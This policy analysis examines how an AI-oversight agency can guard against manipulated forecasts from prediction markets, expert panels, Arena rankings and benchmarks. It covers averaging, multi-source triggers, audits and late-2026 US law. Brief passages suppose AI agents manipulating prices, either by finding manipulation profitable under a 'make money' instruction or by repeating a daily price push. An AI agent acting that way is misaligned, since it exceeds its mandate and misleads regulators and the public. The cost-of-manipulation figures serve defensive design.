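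An institution can avoid open sign-up by inviting a panel of forecasters. Outsiders can't join by creating accounts, but each member has more influence. In a panel of 15, the median is the eighth-lowest answer. If three members agree to answer high, the median moves from the middle of the 12 honest answers to the eighth-lowest of them, at about their 67th percentile.

Many of the people who know most about AI risk work for AI companies or own shares in them, so a panel that excludes everyone with a stake loses their knowledge. The organiser can instead ask members to disclose their employers, investments and bets, and calculate the median with and without those who would gain from a particular answer. If excluding them moves the median from 18% to 17%, their stakes hardly affect the result. If excluding the AI companies' employees raises it to 30%, the institution needs to find out what the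 two groups disagree about.

Disclosure depends on people telling the truth. In June 2026 Kalshi introduced mandatory employment checks for traders in sensitive markets, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. These checks make some lies harder, but they won't reveal a spouse's shares or a consultant's clients. Honest experts may also decline to take part if they have to publish their finances to answer a few questions.

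An outside auditor can examine payments, devices and links between accounts without publishing them. The auditor can also recalculate the signal without its largest contributor, and then without its five largest. If removing one account's trades lowers a price from 30% to 12%, the original price mostly reflected that account's trading. Outside auditors should also review Arena's vote filters and the repairs to benchmark software. Audits are expensive, they miss what happens between visits, and an auditor whom the platform chose and paid has a reason to be lenient.

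### What an average can and can't remove

Averaging is cheap, and the institution can do it without the platform's help. The effect of a steady push on an average is

*Shift in the average = size of the push × time it lasts ÷ length of the averaging period*

A 20-point push that lasts one hour changes a seven-day average by 20 × 1 ÷ 168, or about 0.12 points. A smaller push that persists can change the average much more. The five-point pushes on Manifold lost about a quarter of their effect in a week. If such a push fades steadily, it shifts the average for that week by about 4.4 points.

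Taking the median of hourly prices filters out manipulation that lasts less than half the period, however large the price change. But it does not filter out longer manipulation, and it can't be used to distinguish a patient manipulator from a real change in opinion.

Both methods also delay a correct warning. Suppose the decision threshold is 20%, the risk really jumps from 10% to 50% overnight, and the price follows at once. A seven-day average crosses the threshold after 42 hours, a seven-day median after three and a half days, and a 30-day average after seven and a half days. An agency that might have to act within hours should also check the current price and treat a sudden jump as a reason to investigate.

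### Automatic triggers, several sources and advice

An automatic trigger is fast and predictable, and companies can't lobby officials into ignoring it. But it also gives a manipulator the most to gain, as in the earlier ministry example. Treating the signal as advisory reduces that incentive, but officials can then cite it only when it suits them, and outsiders can't tell whether it affected the decision.

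A trigger that needs several sources falls between these. In the table, each source gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real danger 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for acting | False alarms | Real dangers detected |
|---|---:|---:|
| One source | 5% | 90% |
| Both of two sources | 0.25% | 81% |
| Two of three sources | 0.7% | 97% |

Requiring two sources to agree before acting nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more real dangers. It also helps a manipulator who wants the institution to do nothing, because they only have to suppress one source. If the institution acts when any two of three sources agree, a manipulator who starts with all three against them has to distort two, whether they want to cause an action or prevent one. This rule also produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer real dangers than relying on a single source.

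These advantages shrink quickly if the sources share a weakness. For example, if a false news story causes a false alarm in all three sources 2% of the time, and each source still has a 5% false-alarm rate overall, the two-of-three rule gives a false alarm 2.3% of the time, about three times as often as in the table.

Two sources are not independent if falsifying one would also move the other. For example, false votes on Arena would also move bets on the best AI model. A panel's forecasts may also depend on a market price, because the forecasters may have looked at it before answering. An official can check for independence by asking where each source gets its information and whether the two have ever differed for long. If they haven't, the second source may add no information.

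The CFTC's June 2026 proposal for regulating prediction markets, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, argues that a derivatives price is best read as "one thread in a fabric of information". This is good advice, but an official still needs to know whether the other information came from the same source.

### Whether to publish the rule

If an institution publishes its decision threshold, manipulators learn exactly how far they need to move the signal. Traders also learn when the institution will act, and they may then set a price that already assumes the action, as Bond and colleagues warned. Withholding the threshold avoids both problems only while it stays secret. Staff can leak it, and companies that deal with an agency every week can guess it more easily than the public can. Officials can also move a secret threshold after they have seen the number.

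In most cases an institution should publish its sources, averaging period and threshold, but keep its methods of detecting manipulation secret. Polymarket's head of investigations, for example, would not tell NPR which warning signs set off an alert.

A gradual response reduces the harm from publication. If an inspection budget jumps from zero to $10 million when the estimated risk reaches 20%, manipulating the estimate from 19% to 20% adds $10 million. If the budget instead rises by $500,000 for each percentage point up to 20%, the same manipulation adds $500,000. Some actions, such as delaying a product launch, are hard to take gradually.

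### The law in late 2026

American law covers prediction markets better than any other signal of this kind. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibits schemes to defraud people or manipulate prices in the markets the agency regulates, as well as trading on confidential information in breach of a duty. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* lists other conduct that the agency's enforcement staff said in February 2026 they could pursue, including wash sales and disruptive trading. NPR reports that the agency has so far largely left the policing of prediction markets to the companies that run them.

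Rule 180.1 applies to intentional or reckless conduct, which could make cases about AI agents difficult. An operator who tells an agent to push up a price has clearly broken the rule. If the operator told the agent only to make money, and the agent found manipulation profitable, a court would probably have to decide whether the operator recklessly ignored the risk of manipulation.

Exchanges must watch for attempts to distort prices. They also judge for themselves whether a new contract meets the rule against listing contracts that are readily open to manipulation. An exchange can certify that the contract complies and open trading on the next business day. The CFTC describes its power to block such a contract as limited. It can suspend the listing while it brings proceedings over a false certification or seeks to change the contract's terms, or it can bring an enforcement case.

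So many prediction market contracts are now listed that close review is unlikely. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average of five new contracts a year from 2006 to 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025.

CFTC staff have warned exchanges that contracts may be easier to manipulate if one person or a small group decides the outcome, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports a separate warning about bets on whether someone will say certain words or attend an event. George Santos made such a bet on his own attendance. A market on whether a particular AI company will announce a safety incident has a similar weakness.

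On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on contracts that may be contrary to the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, according to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026). It covers contracts whose outcome depends on crime, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. The CFTC will weigh each of these contracts against a list of factors rather than ban them automatically.

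In the June proposal, a particular risk of manipulation or an unclear way of settling the bet counted against a contract, while the likelihood that a ban would push trading to less regulated foreign markets counted in its favour. The proposal did not apply this test to election markets, so they depend on the general duty not to list contracts that are easy to manipulate. The consultancy KPMG (2026) noted that, under the proposal, exchanges may also be able to trade a contract before the CFTC makes a final decision on it.

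Another new rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. This should help investigators. On 3 December the CFTC proposed restrictions on advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers and betting with credit cards, Gayed reports. Those restrictions would mainly protect customers from the platforms rather than protect prices from manipulators. According to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*, several states are fighting in court to regulate sports bets on these markets as gambling, and the CFTC has proposed writing its claim to exclusive authority into its rules.

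Existing law also bars federal personnel from using confidential government information for personal gain in these markets, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). The proposed Stop Lawmakers From Predicting Act would go further and ban members of Congress from betting on policy and elections, according to Revell (2026), in *New bill would ban lawmakers, their families from betting on prediction markets*. Roll Call's *House panel advances partial prediction market ban* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a partial ban in June 2026.

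Another bill would bar the president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices from prediction markets altogether. It still had no published bill number in early December, according to *Crow, Levin Unveil Bill Barring Officials From Prediction Markets* (Tupikova, 2026). Bans like these mainly prevent insider trading and would not stop a wealthy supporter from pushing up a candidate's odds.

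No comparable law protects Metaculus's forecasts, Manifold's play-money prices, Arena's rankings, benchmark scores or opinion polls. General laws may apply to part of an attack, for instance if someone impersonates a real person or a listed company misleads its investors. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models who give misleading information in response to a request from the European Commission. That could cover a false benchmark score in a reply to the Commission, but not the same score in an advertisement.

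The law can therefore treat the same conduct differently depending on its purpose. Someone who casts false votes on Arena to win a bet on Kalshi has probably manipulated a regulated market, but if they did it to impress a ministry, they may have broken only Arena's terms of use.

### A complete example: a market on a serious AI incident

A US agency that oversees AI companies finds a small prediction market on whether an AI incident will cause at least ten deaths or $500 million of damage in the country by the end of 2027. The figures in this example are invented. The price is 20%, and 40 people have traded. An automated market maker using the constant-product rule holds 10,000 "yes" shares and 2,500 "no" shares.

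The agency can order outside safety tests before a developer releases its next model. The tests would cost the developer $30 million, mostly through delay, and would remove a tenth of the risk. An incident would do $2 billion of harm. The tests are worthwhile if

*risk × 1/10 × $2 billion > $30 million*

which means a risk above 15%. Officials propose to order them automatically whenever the market price is above that level.

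If the true risk is 20%, the tests prevent $40 million of expected harm, so skipping them because the price falsely drops below 15% costs the public a net $10 million. If the true risk is 10%, the tests prevent only $20 million of expected harm, so running them because the price falsely rises above 15% wastes $10 million.

The developer gains most from a lower price. Under Rasooly and Rozzi's formula for this kind of market maker, pushing the price from 20% to 14% takes about $2,390 and buys 2,875 "no" shares. If 20% was right, those shares are worth $2,300 on average, so the expected loss is about $90. A campaigner who wants the tests could cause a false alarm with less money up front. With the same liquidity, pushing the price from 10% to 16% takes about $516, with an expected loss of $110 if 10% was right.

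A seven-day average would not prevent this. If a quarter of the developer's push fades steadily over the week, the price rises from 14% to 15.5% and averages 14.75%, still below the threshold. If other traders undid the whole push every day, an AI agent could repeat it daily for a week, spending at most $16,750, with an expected loss of about $650.

More liquidity would not solve the problem either. Making the market ten times as deep would require a stock of shares worth about $40,000 at the current price, and the sponsor could lose nearly all of it. The developer's expected loss on a single push would rise to only about $920. With a $500 position limit, the developer would need five people with $500 each, whom a large company could easily find.

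The risk of exposure is a far greater deterrent than trading losses, which are so small that the table leaves them out. Suppose exposure would cost the developer $40 million in fines and lost business. Under the automatic trigger, the push reduces the chance of tests by 80 percentage points, from 90% to 10%. Under a two-of-three rule, the market's reading matters only when the other two sources disagree, which happens 20% of the time, so the same push reduces the chance of tests by 16 points.

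| How the agency uses the market | Fall in the chance of tests | Developer's expected gain | Chance of exposure | Expected net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Automatic trigger | 80 points | $24 million | 10% | $20 million |
| One of three sources | 16 points | $4.8 million | 10% | $0.8 million |
| One of three, with verified traders and audits | 16 points | $4.8 million | 30% | −$7.2 million |
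| Only a prompt for review | 1 point | $0.3 million | 10% | −$3.7 million |

The two-of-three rule still leaves the developer a small profit unless identity checks and audits make exposure more likely. The agency can't impose these measures because it doesn't run the market, but it can use the price only as a prompt for review. That would also limit the damage from the campaigner, who may not fear exposure at all. A false alarm would then lead to one extra meeting for the agency, rather than a delay that costs the developer $30 million.

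Suppose the price falls from 20% to 14% without any news. Officials believe manipulation causes 10% of such falls. They learn that two new accounts with the same source of funds did most of the buying, which they would expect in 60% of manipulated falls and 5% of honest ones. This raises the probability of manipulation to 57%.

A panel of invited forecasters has stayed at 19%. Officials would expect the panel not to move in 90% of manipulated falls and 45% of honest ones, so if the two signs are independent, the probability of manipulation rises to 73%. That is enough to stop relying on the price and refer the trades to the exchange and the CFTC, but not to accuse anyone, since the accounts might belong to someone who knows about a new safety measure.

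The incidents covered by the contract could include crimes, such as a cyberattack carried out with an AI agent. The June proposal treated contracts on unlawful acts as likely to be contrary to the public interest, and those on terrorism as highly likely to be. An exchange might therefore have to limit the market to accidents, and the price would then not reflect part of the risk that concerns the agency.

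The market also needs a settlement source. If it uses the agency's own incident register, agency staff will know the answer early and must not trade. Developers could affect the result by reporting an incident late, so the exchange should wait a few months after the end of 2027 before paying out.

The agency should reject the automatic trigger and instead order tests when at least two of three other sources put the risk above 15%. These sources are a panel of 30 invited forecasters who disclose their stakes, the agency's own technical staff, and a partner institute abroad. Each should submit its estimate before seeing the others'. All three should estimate what the risk would be if no new tests were run. If a price or forecast already assumed that the tests would happen, it could fall below 15% and lead the agency to cancel them.

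Paying each panel member $200 a quarter would cost $24,000 a year, and an annual audit might cost another $20,000. For an agency that makes one such decision a year, this $44,000 would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a $10 million mistake by 0.44 percentage points.

The agency can keep watching the market. If the price rises above 15%, or differs from the panel's last median by more than five points, staff should look for the reason within two days and reconvene the panel if they find real news. The price could become one of the formal sources if the exchange verified its traders, several hundred people traded, and past price jumps that no news explained had reversed within a day. Until then, a low price should not be a reason to cancel the tests.
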